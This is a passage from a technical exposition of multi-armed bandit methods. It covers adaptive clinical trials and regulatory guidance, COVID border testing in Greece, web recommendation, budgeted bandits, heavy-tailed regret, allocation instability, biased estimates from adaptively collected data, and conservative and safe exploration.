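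The evidence for ECMO rested on one death. If ECMO made no difference and one of the 12 infants was going to die in any case, an assignment that ignored outcomes would have made that infant the only one on conventional treatment with probability 1/12. That is about 8%, above the usual 5% limit for a false positive.

The rule did well as a bandit strategy, since only one infant received the treatment that turned out to be inferior. But it did not settle the question, and Robertson and colleagues name the extreme imbalance as a motivation for another randomized trial, at Boston Children's Hospital. The doctors there assigned infants to the two treatments with equal probabilities until four had died in one group, and then gave every later infant the other treatment. This was explore-then-commit, with exploration ending once the data were clear. Robertson and colleagues describe the trial's randomization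 as fixed, which fits the first phase, and *Pediatric ECMO Research* lists the trial as an adaptive design, which fits the switch to a single treatment.

According to *Extracorporeal membrane oxygenation (ECMO) in pediatric congenital heart disease*, 6 of 10 infants survived with conventional treatment in Boston, and 28 of 29 survived with ECMO. In four trials combined, survival was 77% with ECMO and 44% without it. The Michigan doctors had therefore identified the better treatment, but regret within their trial does not count the four infants who died on conventional treatment in the later Boston trial. Both teams also drew criticism for how they obtained consent.

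Few trials used adaptive randomization in the next 20 years. One that did, a trial of the antidepressant fluoxetine, used the same urn but began with a period of balanced allocation to avoid large imbalances. *The Bayesian Design of Adaptive Clinical Trials* still presents the Michigan trial as the case that opponents cite. Robertson and colleagues object that the trial is evidence about only one rule, and that other adaptive rules behave very differently.

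### What simulations find

Robertson and colleagues simulated several rules on two treatments that fail in 75% and 65% of patients. With 200 patients, Thompson sampling had a 14% chance of assigning over 20 more patients to the worse treatment than to the better one. The chance was 7% when a fair coin was tossed for each patient, and 1% or less with the play-the-winner urn. Earlier simulations by other researchers had put the risk for Thompson sampling as high as 43% in some cases. The risk depends strongly on the gap between the failure rates. When the better treatment failed in fewer than about 60% of patients, the coin was more likely to produce such an imbalance than any of the adaptive rules.

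Thompson sampling and a rule based on the Gittins index also had the most successes, close to the number for a doctor who knew the better treatment from the start. But the possible gain was small, because with 200 patients, equal groups produce 140 expected failures and giving everyone the better treatment still produces 130. A trial with equal groups needs 654 patients to detect this difference between the treatments with 80% power, and even at that size, giving everyone the better treatment would prevent at most about 33 failures.

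Comparing rules at a fixed number of patients favors those that sacrifice power. *A historical note* (Zhu, Rosenberger and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by sizing each trial to have 80% power. It includes a 2011 letter, which missed a journal's deadline, replying to Edward Korn and Boris Freidlin. They had simulated a single adaptive rule and concluded that such rules offer patients little or nothing. That rule, by Peter Thall and Kyle Wathen, raises the probabilities from Thompson sampling to an exponent below 1 and rescales them, which pulls them towards equality. The letter compares it with a rule by Feifang Hu and Li-Xin Zhang that aims for a preset split of patients between treatments. The table shows the results for treatments that fail in 80% and 65% of patients. The last column multiplies the number of patients on the worse treatment by the difference in failure rates, 0.15.

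| Design | Patients needed | On the worse treatment | Expected failures | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal groups | 219 | 110 | 159 | 16.5 |
| Fixed, two to one for the better treatment | 240 | 80 | 168 | 12.0 |
| Thall and Wathen | 218 | 69 | 152 | 10.4 |
| Hu and Zhang | 210 | 90 | 150 | 13.5 |

Zhu and colleagues prefer the Hu–Zhang rule, which needs the fewest patients and has the fewest failures. However, much of its advantage comes from the smaller trial. The nine patients it does not enroll still need treatment, and if they receive the better one afterwards, that treatment will fail in about six of them. The rule then saves three failures compared with equal groups, instead of nine. Regret counts only the failures that a better choice would have avoided, and the Thall–Wathen rule does better on that measure, but its allocations vary twice as much from one trial to the next.

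In a commentary published with the letter, Sofía Villar lists assumptions behind Korn and Freidlin's conclusion, including that a trial cannot stop early and that the new treatment is never worse than the old one. She argues that changing any one of these assumptions can change the conclusion.

### Current trials and the regulators

Several large trials now include adaptive randomization. I-SPY 2, a cancer trial, assigns more patients to the drugs that work best for tumours with similar biological markers, and REMAP-CAP does something similar for severe pneumonia. Robertson and colleagues caution that adaptive randomization is only one element of these trials, and in I-SPY 2 the ability to drop drugs and add new ones was arguably more important.

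*Bayesian adaptive clinical trial designs for respiratory medicine* describes endTB, a trial of five new regimens against drug-resistant tuberculosis. Its main outcome was treatment success after 73 weeks. A trial may have enrolled most of its patients by then, so the designers based the randomization on earlier signs of success. This solves the problem of delay only if the early signs predict the final outcome. In 2025 the investigators reported that three of the five regimens were not substantially worse than standard treatment.

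Regulators permit adaptive randomization but expect sponsors to justify it. The most recent guidance is *E20 Adaptive Designs for Clinical Trials* (2025), which the US Food and Drug Administration published as a draft. It comes from the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), in which regulators and drug companies agree on common rules. E20 acknowledges that adaptive randomization may give fewer patients an inferior treatment, but its main concern is changes over time, which violate the assumption of fixed distributions.

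For example, suppose a new drug has no effect. Doctors divide the first 100 patients equally between the new drug and a control group, and 60 fail to recover, 31 in the control group and 29 on the new drug. The difference is luck, but it makes the new drug look slightly better, so 80 of the next 100 patients receive it. Care has improved in the meantime, and only 30% of the second 100 fail to recover.

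| | Control | New drug |
|---|---|---|
| First 100 patients | 31 of 50 | 29 of 50 |
| Next 100 patients | 6 of 20 | 24 of 80 |
| All patients | 37 of 70 (53%) | 53 of 130 (41%) |

The new drug appears to prevent about one failure in every eight patients, although the two groups differed by only two failures in the first period and had the same failure rate in the second. A larger trial would not remove this error. The drafters suggest changing the probabilities only once or a few times and combining the results of the stages with weights fixed in advance. Other methods can also correct for time trends, but the trial may then have less power than one with fixed probabilities.

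The drafters also warn that adaptive allocation may leave too few patients on a treatment that is less effective but safer overall. They discourage deterministic rules, such as the one Robbins studied with coins, which stays with a treatment after a success and switches after a failure. A doctor who can predict the next assignment might hold back a frail patient until the preferred treatment comes up. The same concern applies to UCB1 and the Gittins index.

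Drug companies welcomed most of the draft ICH E20 guideline, but Eglovitch (2026) reports in *EU pharmaceutical groups suggest fixes to ICH E20 guideline* that they objected to having to justify adaptive designs more thoroughly than conventional ones. The FDA labels the draft "Not for implementation", and ICH made a different guideline final in June 2026, according to Swissmedic's *Meeting of the International Council for Harmonisation*.

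### Border tests in Greece

In the summer of 2020, Greece reopened its borders but could test only a fraction of arriving travellers for COVID-19. From August to November, a system called Eva decided whom to test. Travellers filled in a form before arrival, and Eva grouped them into types by origin, age and sex. Each type was an arm, and testing one of its members was a play. Eva used a version of the Gittins index to direct tests to types with high estimated infection rates and to types whose rates were still uncertain.

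The problem differed from the stochastic bandit in several ways. Infection rates changed from week to week, so Eva relied on recent results. Results took a day or two, so it also had to account for tests still in the laboratory. Greek authorities used Eva's estimates to decide which countries' travellers needed a negative test before departure, which changed who arrived later. The problem was unusually favorable in one respect, because finding an infection was useful in itself as well as informative.

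Hamsa Bastani, Kimon Drakopoulos, Vishal Gupta and colleagues reported in *Nature* in 2021 that Eva found 1.85 times as many infected travellers without symptoms as random testing would have, and 1.25 to 1.45 times as many as rules based only on published figures such as each country's case numbers. They calculated these gains from Eva's own data because Greece did not run the alternatives side by side. For the comparison with random testing, they could weight each result by the inverse of the probability of testing that traveller, the same correction that Exp3 makes.

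### Choosing what to show online

Websites come much closer to the assumptions of bandit theory. They have millions of visitors, they can see within seconds whether a visitor clicked, and showing one visitor a dull headline has almost no effect on the next. A single mistake does almost no harm, so here the large number of decisions justifies the effort.

In 2010, Lihong Li, Wei Chu, John Langford and Robert Schapire tested LinUCB on choosing the main story for Yahoo's front page. They ran it on a log of past visits in which Yahoo had picked stories at random, rather than on live visitors. If the algorithm chose the story that the visitor had actually seen, they kept the visit and gave the algorithm the result. Otherwise they discarded the visit. Because the logged choices were random, the remaining visits were a fair sample of what the algorithm would have encountered live. With 20 stories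 to choose from, only about one visit in 20 is kept, so the method needs a very long log. On more than 33 million visits, LinUCB got 12.5% more clicks than a bandit algorithm that ignored who the visitor was.

A recent test shows a limit of such methods. According to Le Fil IA's *Améliorer la conversion à chaque étape du tunnel d'acquisition* (2026), a machine-written French summary of a post on Amazon's blog, Amazon Payments used LinUCB to choose which content to show customers during sign-up for a product. For seven weeks, the company compared the algorithm with its existing page. The share of customers who completed the process rose by a high single-digit percentage in one group but did not improve in another.

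The company attributed the failure to the content, not the algorithm. This is plausible, because regret compares a learner only with the best available arm. If none of the new variants suits a group of customers better than the existing page, even a learner with zero regret cannot improve on that page for them. But the same result could occur if good variants existed and seven weeks of traffic was too little to find them. Showing all the variants at random to a small share of that group would help distinguish the two explanations.

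Amazon chose a deterministic rule because it can reproduce and explain every decision, whereas regulators prefer randomized rules in medical trials. Customers cannot exploit a predictable next page the way doctors might exploit a predictable next treatment. However, a log of deterministic choices contains no results for the pages that the rule would not have shown to a given customer, so Amazon cannot use it to evaluate other rules the way Li and his colleagues used Yahoo's random log.

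The size of a reported gain also depends on the baseline. Amazon used a bandit algorithm to choose the layout of a message promoting one of its services, and after a week the algorithm's conversion rate was 21% above that of the median layout. Showing all layouts at random for a few days and then keeping the best one would also beat the median.

The choice of loss matters as much as the choice of algorithm. *Customer Acquisition via Display Advertising Using Multi-Armed Bandit Experiments* reports on a two-month campaign for a bank in which a bandit policy brought in 8% more customers than a control policy at no extra cost. In simulations based on the same campaign, maximizing clicks instead would have brought in about 10% fewer new customers. Clicks are easier to learn from because they are more frequent than new accounts, but the ads that get the most clicks are not the ones that bring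 in the most customers.

In payment processing, feedback is fast but the stakes are higher. When a bank declines a payment, the processor does not learn whether the bank would have accepted it in another form. In *Contextual Bandits in Payment Processing*, Vangara and Egg (2025) studied this problem at Adyen, which handles payments for merchants. The algorithm they studied fits a model to past results and uses it to set the probabilities of the next choices, whose results then train the next model. They found that this loop made performance fluctuate from one iteration to the next.

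### Repairs and engineering tests

The repair example fits the stochastic bandit fairly well if the alerts concern different machines and the technicians soon learn whether each repair worked. Treatments also differ in price, so the loss has to include the price of the treatment as well as failures. Suppose a failed repair costs $500 in downtime, and the treatments cost $120, $50 and $10.

| Treatment | Expected downtime cost | Price | Total |
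|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $100 | $120 | $220 |
| 2 | $150 | $50 | $200 |
| 3 | $250 | $10 | $260 |

Treatment 2 is now the best, although it fails more often than treatment 1. To keep losses between 0 and 1, the technicians can divide by $620, the most that one alert can cost. The gap between the two best treatments is then 0.03 instead of 0.1, so the technicians need roughly ten times as much data to tell them apart. Ignoring prices would make learning easier but lead them to the wrong treatment.

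In bench testing, by contrast, an engineer who loads three bracket designs until they break loses one specimen per test, whichever design it is. Only the final choice matters, so the right measure is simple regret. *Adaptive Experimental Design for Policy Learning* (Kato, Okumura and colleagues, 2025) studies experiments of this kind, in which the best choice may also depend on a context. Its rule estimates the variance of each arm's results during the experiment. With two arms, it divides the tests in proportion to the standard deviations, which is also the split that gives a trial the most power. With three or more, it divides them in proportion to the variances.

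For the three treatments, this rule would assign about 26%, 34% and 40% of the tests, with the largest share going to the treatment that fails most often. These shares are only an illustration, because the theory assumes that an arm's variance doesn't depend on its mean, which is not true of failures and successes. Such a split would cause about 155 extra failures on 1,000 customers' machines, more than random choice would, but it would harm nobody on a bench.

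Kato and colleagues also prove a lower bound on the worst-case simple regret. If there is no context, it is about

⅛ √(Σₐ σ²(a)/T)

where σ²(a) is the variance of arm a. If the engineer wants to choose separately for M kinds of machine, the bound is √M times as large, so keeping the same accuracy takes M times as many tests.

### Bandits with knapsacks

Adding the price to the loss works if the technicians can buy unlimited parts. It fails if they have a fixed stock, because the value of a part then depends on how many are left and how many machines are still to come. In 2013, Ashwinkumar Badanidiyuru, Robert Kleinberg and Aleksandrs Slivkins introduced *bandits with knapsacks* for such problems. Each play of an arm has an outcome and uses up some of one or more resources, each with a budget. Both the outcome and the amount used may be random, with distributions the learner does not know.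 The game ends after T rounds or as soon as a resource runs out.

Suppose the technicians expect 1,000 alerts and have 800 spare parts. Treatment 1 uses two parts per machine, treatment 2 uses one and treatment 3 uses none.

| Plan | Machines treated | Expected repairs |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment 1 only | 400 | 320 |
| Treatment 2 only | 800 | 560 |
| Treatment 3 only | 1,000 | 500 |
| Treatment 1 on 400, treatment 3 on 600 | 1,000 | 620 |
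| Treatment 2 on 800, treatment 3 on 200 | 1,000 | 660 |

The best plan mixes treatments 2 and 3 and leaves out treatment 1, which would be the best choice without a budget. This mix repairs 100 more machines than any single treatment, so comparing the learner with the best single arm, as ordinary regret does, would set too low a standard.

To find the best mix in general, let p(a) be the share of alerts that get treatment a, c(a) the average number of parts it uses, and B the stock. The technicians choose the shares to maximize

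Σₐ p(a)(1 − μ(a))

subject to Σₐ p(a) c(a) ≤ B/T and Σₐ p(a) ≤ 1. This is a linear program with two constraints, one for parts and one for time, and such a program always has a best solution with at most two shares above zero. With d resources besides time, the best mix needs at most d + 1 arms.

The best mix of treatments depends on the number of parts in stock. With 1,400 parts, it is best to use treatment 1 on 400 machines and treatment 2 on 600, for 740 expected repairs. With 2,000 parts, it is best to use treatment 1 alone.

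The value of an extra part explains these switches. Going from treatment 3 to treatment 2 takes one part and raises the chance of a successful repair by 0.2. Going from treatment 2 to treatment 1 takes another part and adds only 0.1. When parts are scarce, the technicians should use them all to go from treatment 3 to treatment 2. An extra part is then worth 0.2 repairs. If the technicians subtract 0.2 for every part a treatment uses, treatments 2 and 3 tie at 0.5 and treatment 1 scores 0.4.

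A learner can find the price as it goes. For each alert, it computes an optimistic estimate of each treatment's success rate, subtracts the current price of the parts the treatment uses, and picks the treatment with the highest result. It raises the price when the stock falls faster than 0.8 parts per alert and lowers it when the stock falls more slowly. The price then settles near 0.2, and the learner alternates between treatments 2 and 3 without solving the linear program.

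Regret now compares the learner with the best policy that knows all the distributions. If that policy has an expected total of OPT successes, Badanidiyuru and his colleagues proved that the best possible worst-case regret is of order

√(K × OPT) + OPT × √(K/B)

up to logarithmic factors, provided that no play uses more than one unit of a resource. In the example, a unit is two parts, so B is 400 and the formula gives about 100 lost repairs out of 660. With ten times as many alerts and parts, it gives about 320 out of 6,600. If the stock stays at 800 parts while the number of alerts grows, the second term eventually grows in proportion to OPT, because the technicians run out of parts before they have learned how best to use them.

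## When low average regret is not enough

A regret bound limits the average regret over many hypothetical runs of the same problem, but a hospital or a repair shop has only one run. Suppose two methods both have a regret of 30 over 1,000 alerts. The first causes about 30 extra failures in every run. The second causes none in 70% of runs and 100 in the other 30%, because it sometimes settles on treatment 2 at the start. Most managers would prefer the first method.

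### Rare runs with very large regret

The regret of a single run uses the actual number of plays instead of the expected number:

regret of a run = Σₐ Δ(a) N(a)

Its average over all runs is R(T). Fan and Glynn (2023), in *The Fragility of Optimized Bandit Algorithms*, studied how often it is far above that average. They considered algorithms that reach the Lai–Robbins constant, the smallest possible long-run multiple of ln T, such as KL-UCB and Thompson sampling. For normally distributed losses, they proved that

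P(regret of a run > x) ≈ 1/x

for x between any small power of T and a fixed fraction of T. The formula gives the correct power of x but leaves out constants and logarithms. Runs with a regret above x add at least x times their probability to the average, so this probability can never exceed R(T)/x. These algorithms therefore have about the heaviest tail that logarithmic regret allows. The standard deviation of their regret grows roughly like √T, while the mean grows like ln T. At a million rounds, √T is 1,000 and ln T is 14.

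These runs start with bad luck on the best arm. Suppose treatment 1 fails every time the technicians first try it. After n failures in a row, the evidence that its failure rate is above 0.3 is n ln(1/0.3). If this exceeds ln T, KL-UCB stays with treatment 2 until the end, ignoring the small margin around treatment 2's own average. That takes n = ln T/ln(1/0.3) failures, and their probability is

0.2ⁿ = T^(−1.34)

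For 1,000 alerts, n is between 5 and 6 and the probability is about one in 10,000.

Good luck on an inferior arm does not have the same effect, because Treatment 2 would have to keep looking better than it is through hundreds of uses, and the probability of that shrinks exponentially with T. Fan and Glynn proved that in runs with very large regret, the inferior arms' sample averages are close to their true means.

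Normal losses have a heavier tail because a start can be arbitrarily bad. Suppose the variance is 1 and the first n losses of the best arm average m above the mean of the second-best arm. The learner drops the best arm until round T if nm²/2 reaches ln T. Such a start has a probability of about

exp(−n(m + Δ)²/2) = T^(−(1 + Δ/m)²)

and the exponent approaches −1 as m grows. A repair can do no worse than fail, so the exponent for the three treatments stays at −1.34. It moves closer to −1 when the gap is small. With failure rates of 20% and 24%, it is −1.13.

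The tail gets even heavier if the algorithm's assumptions are wrong. Suppose treatment 1 fails on 20% of machines overall, but its failures come in clusters, as they might with defective batches. The next machine it treats fails with probability 50% after a failure and 12.5% after a success. Fan and Glynn calculate an exponent of −0.58 here, so even the expected regret grows at least like T^0.42 instead of ln T. For normal losses whose variance is twice what the algorithm assumes, the exponent is −0.5 and the expected regret grows at least roughly like √T.

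Their remedy is more exploration. KL-UCB with (1 + b) ln t in place of ln t has a tail exponent 1 + b times as large, but its long-run regret is also 1 + b times the Lai–Robbins value. No algorithm can guarantee an exponent of −(1 + b) on every problem with less long-run regret. For the repairs, b = 1 raises the formula's result from 34 to 68 extra failures at 1,000 alerts, while the risk of about 100 extra failures falls from one in 10,000 to about one in 100 million. If the machines really are independent, that reduction in risk isn't worth the added regret. The stronger reason to explore more is to protect against wrong assumptions. For the clustered failures, b = 1 moves the exponent from −0.58 to −1.16, which is enough to keep the expected regret logarithmic.

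Fan and Glynn proved matching upper bounds on the tail only for families in which one number, such as the failure probability, determines the distribution. Panda and Agrawal (2026), in *Regret Tail Characterization of Optimal Bandit Algorithms with Generic Rewards*, removed this restriction. Their algorithm computes each arm's optimistic estimate from its full record of losses, not just their average. It reaches the best possible constant for a much larger class, including arbitrary losses between 0 and 1 and some losses with no upper limit, and they bounded its tail for the whole class. When losses take finitely many values, such as downtime in whole hours, their bound matches Fan and Glynn's lower bound exactly.

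### Two runs, two allocations

Even when regret is zero, two runs of the same algorithm can divide their plays between the arms very differently. *Bandit Allocational Instability* reports 20,000 simulated runs of Thompson sampling on two arms that both fail half the time, so every choice is equally good and regret is always zero. Each run had 5,000 plays, and the number that went to the first arm was spread over almost the entire range from 0 to 5,000. If the arms were two equally good suppliers, one of them could receive almost no orders by chance.

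An algorithm is *stable* if N(a), the number of plays of each arm a, becomes predictable as T grows. Formally, there must be non-random numbers n⋆(a), growing without limit, such that N(a)/n⋆(a) gets close to 1 with high probability. UCB1 is stable. Praharaj and Khamaru (2025) proved in *On Instability of Minimax Optimal Optimism-Based Bandit Algorithms* that MOSS and eight related algorithms are not. All nine have the best possible worst-case rate. Among them, AdaUCB and the 2017 combination of KL-UCB and MOSS also reach the Lai–Robbins constant.

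The proof uses identical arms. After n plays, chance moves an arm's average by about 1/√n. Late in the game, MOSS's margin is also a constant times 1/√n, so it is too small to outweigh chance differences. With a probability that doesn't vanish as T grows, one arm gets ahead early and stays ahead until the end. With two arms, that arm gets at least three quarters of all plays, and by symmetry it can be either one. UCB1's margin is wider by a factor that grows with T, so the learner returns to the other arm before the difference becomes large.

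This instability is a consequence of low regret. Chen and Lu, who wrote *Bandit Allocational Instability*, define *allocation variability* as the largest standard deviation of any arm's number of plays. They proved that for any learner with sublinear worst-case regret,

worst-case regret × worst-case variability ≥ order T^(3/2)

With two arms, a rough argument shows why. Let g(Δ) be the expected number of plays of the inferior arm when the gap is Δ. With no gap, g is T/2 by symmetry. If the worst-case regret is R, then Δ g(Δ) is at most R, so g must drop to T/4 or below by the time Δ reaches 4R/T. But the learner sees at most T losses, so it cannot distinguish gaps that differ by about 1/√T. The range from 0 to 4R/T contains about 4R/√T steps of that size, so g must fall by about T^(3/2)/(16R) in at least one of them. For a gap in that step, the learner cannot tell which number of plays is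 right, so the number of times it plays the inferior arm varies from run to run by about that much.

For a million rounds, T^(3/2) is a billion, so, ignoring constants, a learner with a regret of 1,000 has a variability of order a million, the largest possible. With a regret of 10,000, the variability can be as low as 100,000. Every learner with sublinear regret has a variability that grows faster than √T. If a platform's aversion to variable allocations grows faster than the square of the variability, that aversion therefore grows faster than T. The platform should stop learning and split its traffic evenly, which has a regret of at most order T.

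Chen and Lu proved their lower bound only in the limit as T goes to infinity. Wang, Ye and Zhong (2026), in *Toward the Optimal Regret–Instability Trade-off in Multi-Armed Bandits*, proved it for every finite T, with a constant that does not depend on the number of arms, as long as the regret is below a fixed fraction of T. They also designed an algorithm that matches the bound up to a factor of ln K. The algorithm modifies UCB1 so that an arm's optimistic estimate can only become less favorable as the arm gets more plays, and it gives arms with few plays a small extra advantage. A parameter sets the size of this advantage, so the user can accept more regret in return for more predictable allocations.

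Heavy-tailed regret and unstable allocations need different remedies. Very large regret occurs when one arm is clearly worse than another, and modest extra exploration makes it much rarer. Allocations vary most when arms are nearly tied, and reducing that variation raises the worst-case regret in proportion.

### Why an arm's average loss is too high

People often want to use a bandit algorithm's data for another purpose. The doctors in the trials of the previous section needed to know how much better one treatment was, and a parts supplier might want to know treatment 1's true failure rate. The treatment's average loss in the data is a biased estimate of that rate.

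Two rounds are enough to show this. The technicians use treatment 1 on the first machine. If it works, they use it again on the second machine, and if it fails, they switch to treatment 2.

| First use of treatment 1 | Second use | Probability | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fails | none | 0.20 | 1 |
| Works | works | 0.64 | 0 |
| Works | fails | 0.16 | 0.5 |

The expected average loss is 0.20 × 1 + 0.16 × 0.5 = 0.28, although the true failure rate is 0.2. The expected average is too high because the technicians collect more data after a lucky start, which moves the average back towards the true rate, but stop after an unlucky one, so the bad average remains in the record.

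Each individual loss is still a fair draw. On average, the technicians have 0.36 failures in 1.8 uses, which is exactly 20%. The bias arises because they divide by a number of uses that depends on the results. Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2019), in *Are sample means in multi-armed bandits positively or negatively biased?*, give the general formula

bias = −Cov(average loss of a, N(a)) / E[N(a)]

In the example, the covariance is −0.144 and the expected number of uses is 1.8, so the bias is 0.08.

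*Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias* (Nie, Tian and colleagues, 2017) proves that every arm's average loss is too high in expectation under a wide range of rules, including the greedy rule, ε-greedy and a version of UCB. (The bias in the title is negative because the paper uses rewards.) The proof assumes that a better record never makes the learner less likely to choose an arm, and that when the learner passes over an arm, that arm's results don't affect which of the others it chooses. In one example, the learner tries two arms once each and then gives one more play to the one that did better, choosing the first if they tie. For treatments 1 and 2, the paper's formulas give expected averages of 25.6% and 32.1% instead of the true 20% and 30%. The bias is larger for the better treatment, so the apparent difference shrinks from 10 percentage points to 6.5.

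The bias can also be upward. Shin and colleagues showed that stopping an experiment because the results look good, or picking the best-looking arm at the end, makes an arm look better than it is. If the technicians test treatment 3, which works half the time, until its first success, the success rate they report will average 69%. A firm that runs a bandit algorithm, stops when one version looks good and reports that version's average combines all three effects, so the result may be too high or too low.

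Wang, Chen and Lu (2026), in *Sharp Characterization of Bias in Post-Bandit Inference*, calculated the size of the bias for rules whose margin is f/√N(a). For UCB1, f is √(2 ln T). If M arms are tied for best, each one's average loss is too high by about

(1 − 1/M) σ/f

standard errors, where σ is the standard deviation of its losses. The corresponding figure for an inferior arm is σ/f, and the bias of a single best arm is much smaller. With two tied arms, σ = 1 and 1,000 rounds, the bias is 0.13 standard errors. A one-sided test of whether one arm's loss is above its true value would then raise a false alarm about 6.5% of the time instead of 5%, and still about 6% after a million rounds. For two tied treatments that fail on 20% of machines, the bias is only 0.05 standard errors.

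After a long run of UCB1, then, ordinary averages are nearly right. UCB1's wide margin keeps their bias small but also raises regret. The bias is proportional to 1/f and regret on a given problem to f², so halving the bias quadruples the regret.

### When confidence intervals fail

The usual 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the average. It is valid for large samples because the average then follows a normal distribution. The average still does so when a stable algorithm collects the data, but it may not when an unstable one does, because the sample size then depends on the early results.

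Praharaj and Khamaru simulated the nine unstable algorithms for 10,000 rounds on two identical arms with normal losses. For every algorithm, the standard confidence intervals contained the true mean much less often than they should.

*Confidence Intervals for Policy Evaluation in Adaptive Experiments* (Hadad, Hirshberg and colleagues, 2019) simulates a simple experiment with two equally good arms. The experiment assigns the first half of the cases to the arms at random. In the second half, it gives each case to the arm with the better average with probability 90%. Across a million simulations of a million cases each, the bias in the arms' averages was still noticeable relative to their standard errors.

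Importance weighting, the correction that Exp3 uses, removes the bias, but the estimate still does not follow a normal distribution. If the arm did well in the first half, it gets many cases and the estimate is accurate, but if it did badly, the few results it gets have large weights and the estimate is noisy. The estimate's distribution is therefore a mixture of a narrow one and a wide one, so a confidence interval that assumes a normal distribution is wrong.

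### Repairing the statistics

Hadad and colleagues add two corrections to importance weighting. They subtract a running prediction of the arm's loss, so that only the prediction errors get the large weights. They also give less weight to rounds in which the arm had a small probability, which keeps a few rounds from dominating the result. With suitable weights, the estimate divided by its estimated standard error follows a normal distribution for large samples, even if the probabilities never converge. The method requires every arm to have a known, positive probability in every round, so it works with Thompson sampling but not with UCB1, whose probabilities are always 0 or 1.

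Another approach is to change the algorithm. Standard Thompson sampling appears to be unstable when several arms are tied for best. *Optimism Stabilizes Thompson Sampling for Adaptive Inference* (2026) proves that a version with an added optimistic bonus is stable for any number of arms. *Stabilizing Bandits using Regularization* (2026) proves the same for a class of algorithms related to Exp3. It also proves that no stable algorithm can have worst-case regret of order √T. The additional factor is a power of ln T, which the paper attributes to the requirement of valid inference.

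Technicians can also force exploration by setting aside a fixed share of machines for random assignment and using only those for statistics. Setting aside 5% of 1,000 alerts causes about 7 extra failures and leaves only about 17 results per treatment, so the interval for treatment 1 would extend about 19 percentage points in each direction. Requiring a minimum probability for each arm without separating the data is not enough because, as Hadad and colleagues point out, an algorithm can still favor one of two tied arms by chance for a whole run.

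The safest method is an *always-valid* test, which remains valid under any rule for choosing arms and any rule for stopping. *Multi-Armed Sequential Hypothesis Testing by Betting* (Sandoval, Waudby-Smith and Jordan, 2026) develops such tests for the claim that no arm is good. Suppose the claim is that every treatment fails on at least 30% of machines. The technicians bet against it, starting with an imaginary dollar and multiplying their money by 8/7 after each success and by 2/3 after each failure. If the failure rate is exactly 30%, the average factor is 0.7 × 8/7 + 0.3 × 2/3 = 1, and if it is higher, the average factor is below 1. So if the claim is true, the bets are never favorable, whichever treatment they choose. By Ville's inequality, the probability that their money ever reaches $20 is then at most 1/20. If their money does reach $20, they can stop immediately and reject the claim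 at the 5% level.

With treatment 1, the logarithm of the technicians' money grows by 0.026 per machine on average, so they need about 116 machines to reach $20. They don't know that treatment 1 is the best one to bet on, but the algorithm by Sandoval and colleagues finds the most informative arm and achieves the same long-run growth rate as someone who knew which arm that was.

An always-valid confidence interval contains every failure rate that such tests have not yet rejected. These intervals hold at every sample size without relying on normal distributions, but Praharaj and Khamaru note that intervals based on stability are often substantially shorter.

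### Staying close to a baseline

A shop that has used treatment 2 for years may refuse to let a learning algorithm do much worse at any point, even if the algorithm would do better in the end. In 2016, Yifan Wu, Roshan Shariff, Tor Lattimore and Csaba Szepesvári introduced *conservative bandits* for this situation. One arm is the current practice, called the baseline, and at every moment the learner's expected number of successes so far must be at least, say, 90% of what the baseline would have achieved.

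Treatment 2 succeeds on 70% of machines, so the technicians must average at least 63%. Before each alert, their algorithm gets a suggestion from UCB and follows it only if the total number of successes would stay above the limit even if every treatment were as bad as its pessimistic estimate. Otherwise it uses treatment 2. A treatment without any data has a pessimistic estimate of zero, so the technicians must use treatment 2 on nine machines before they can try treatment 1 on one. As treatment 1 succeeds, its pessimistic estimate rises and the limit restricts the algorithm less.

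Suppose treatment 1 succeeds on 80% of the machines the technicians try it on, and the pessimistic estimate subtracts a Hoeffding margin for 99.9% confidence. The technicians then need to use treatment 2 about 73 times in total before they can use treatment 1 freely, which adds about 7 failures. If they may fall only 1% short of the baseline, they need about 1,150 uses, which adds about 115 failures. Apart from logarithms, this additional regret does not grow with T. In the worst case it is of order K divided by the product of the permitted shortfall and the baseline's success rate, and Wu and his colleagues proved that no algorithm can avoid a term of this kind.

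The restriction applies only to the total, so it allows a risky trial on one machine when past successes with treatment 2 can offset a failure. Those successes don't help the owner of that machine.

### Losses that no later round can repair

Regret bounds assume that losses lie between 0 and 1 and that play continues. Suppose a new treatment can set the whole workshop on fire, which would be as bad as 10,000 failed repairs. The technicians can divide all losses by 10,000 to keep them in range, but this shrinks the gap between treatments 1 and 2 from 0.1 to 0.00001. UCB1's bound on the number of plays then grows by a factor of 100 million, so the guarantee is still true but has no practical value.

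Even a very low rate of mistakes is too high if one mistake ends the game. Suppose a learner's risk of a fire in round t is 1/(t + 1). Its average risk per round goes to zero, and its total expected number of fires, if it could continue after each one, would grow only logarithmically. But the probability that it gets through T rounds without a fire is

½ × ⅔ × … × T/(T + 1) = 1/(T + 1)

or about one in a thousand for 1,000 alerts. To be safe, the learner needs a total risk that stays small over the whole run.

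Trial and error alone cannot provide that. Before the first fire, a dangerous treatment has the same record as a safe one. After n uses without a fire, the technicians can only conclude, with 95% confidence, that the risk per use is below about 3/n. They would need about 30,000 uses without a fire to show that it is below one in 10,000. If the risk is one in 1,000, there is a 63% chance of a fire within the first 1,000 uses. Exploring more, which is the remedy for heavy tails, makes this problem worse. Technicians can avoid the risk by never trying anything new, but only if they already know that their current treatment is safe.

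The usual reply is that the learner needs information from somewhere else. In 2024, Benjamin Plaut, Hanlin Zhu and Stuart Russell studied a learner that can ask a mentor what to do. They measured success by the probability of avoiding catastrophe in every round, which is a product like the one above instead of a sum. They proved that, in general, any learner either asks for help in a fixed share of rounds or is almost certain to cause a catastrophe. But if the learner can apply what it learns to similar cases, and the mentor's way of acting is simple enough to learn in an ordinary online problem where catastrophes can't happen, the share of rounds in which it needs help goes to zero. Its additional risk compared with the mentor's also goes to zero. For the technicians, the mentor might be an engineer who knows which machines contain flammable parts. This works only if the engineer's knowledge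 covers the new treatment.

Prior knowledge about how risks change can also replace some trials. In 2015, Yanan Sui, Alkis Gotovos, Joel Burdick and Andreas Krause presented an algorithm that starts from a setting known to be safe and moves only to settings that it can show to be safe using its model. Suppose a repair tool heats a part to 80 degrees at a pressure of 5 bar, the part catches fire at 90 degrees, and engineers know that each additional bar adds at most 2 degrees. The technicians can then try any pressure below 10 bar. If they measure only 84 degrees at 9 bar, they can try any pressure below 12 bar. They may never find the best pressure, because it could lie beyond a range that they cannot show to be safe.
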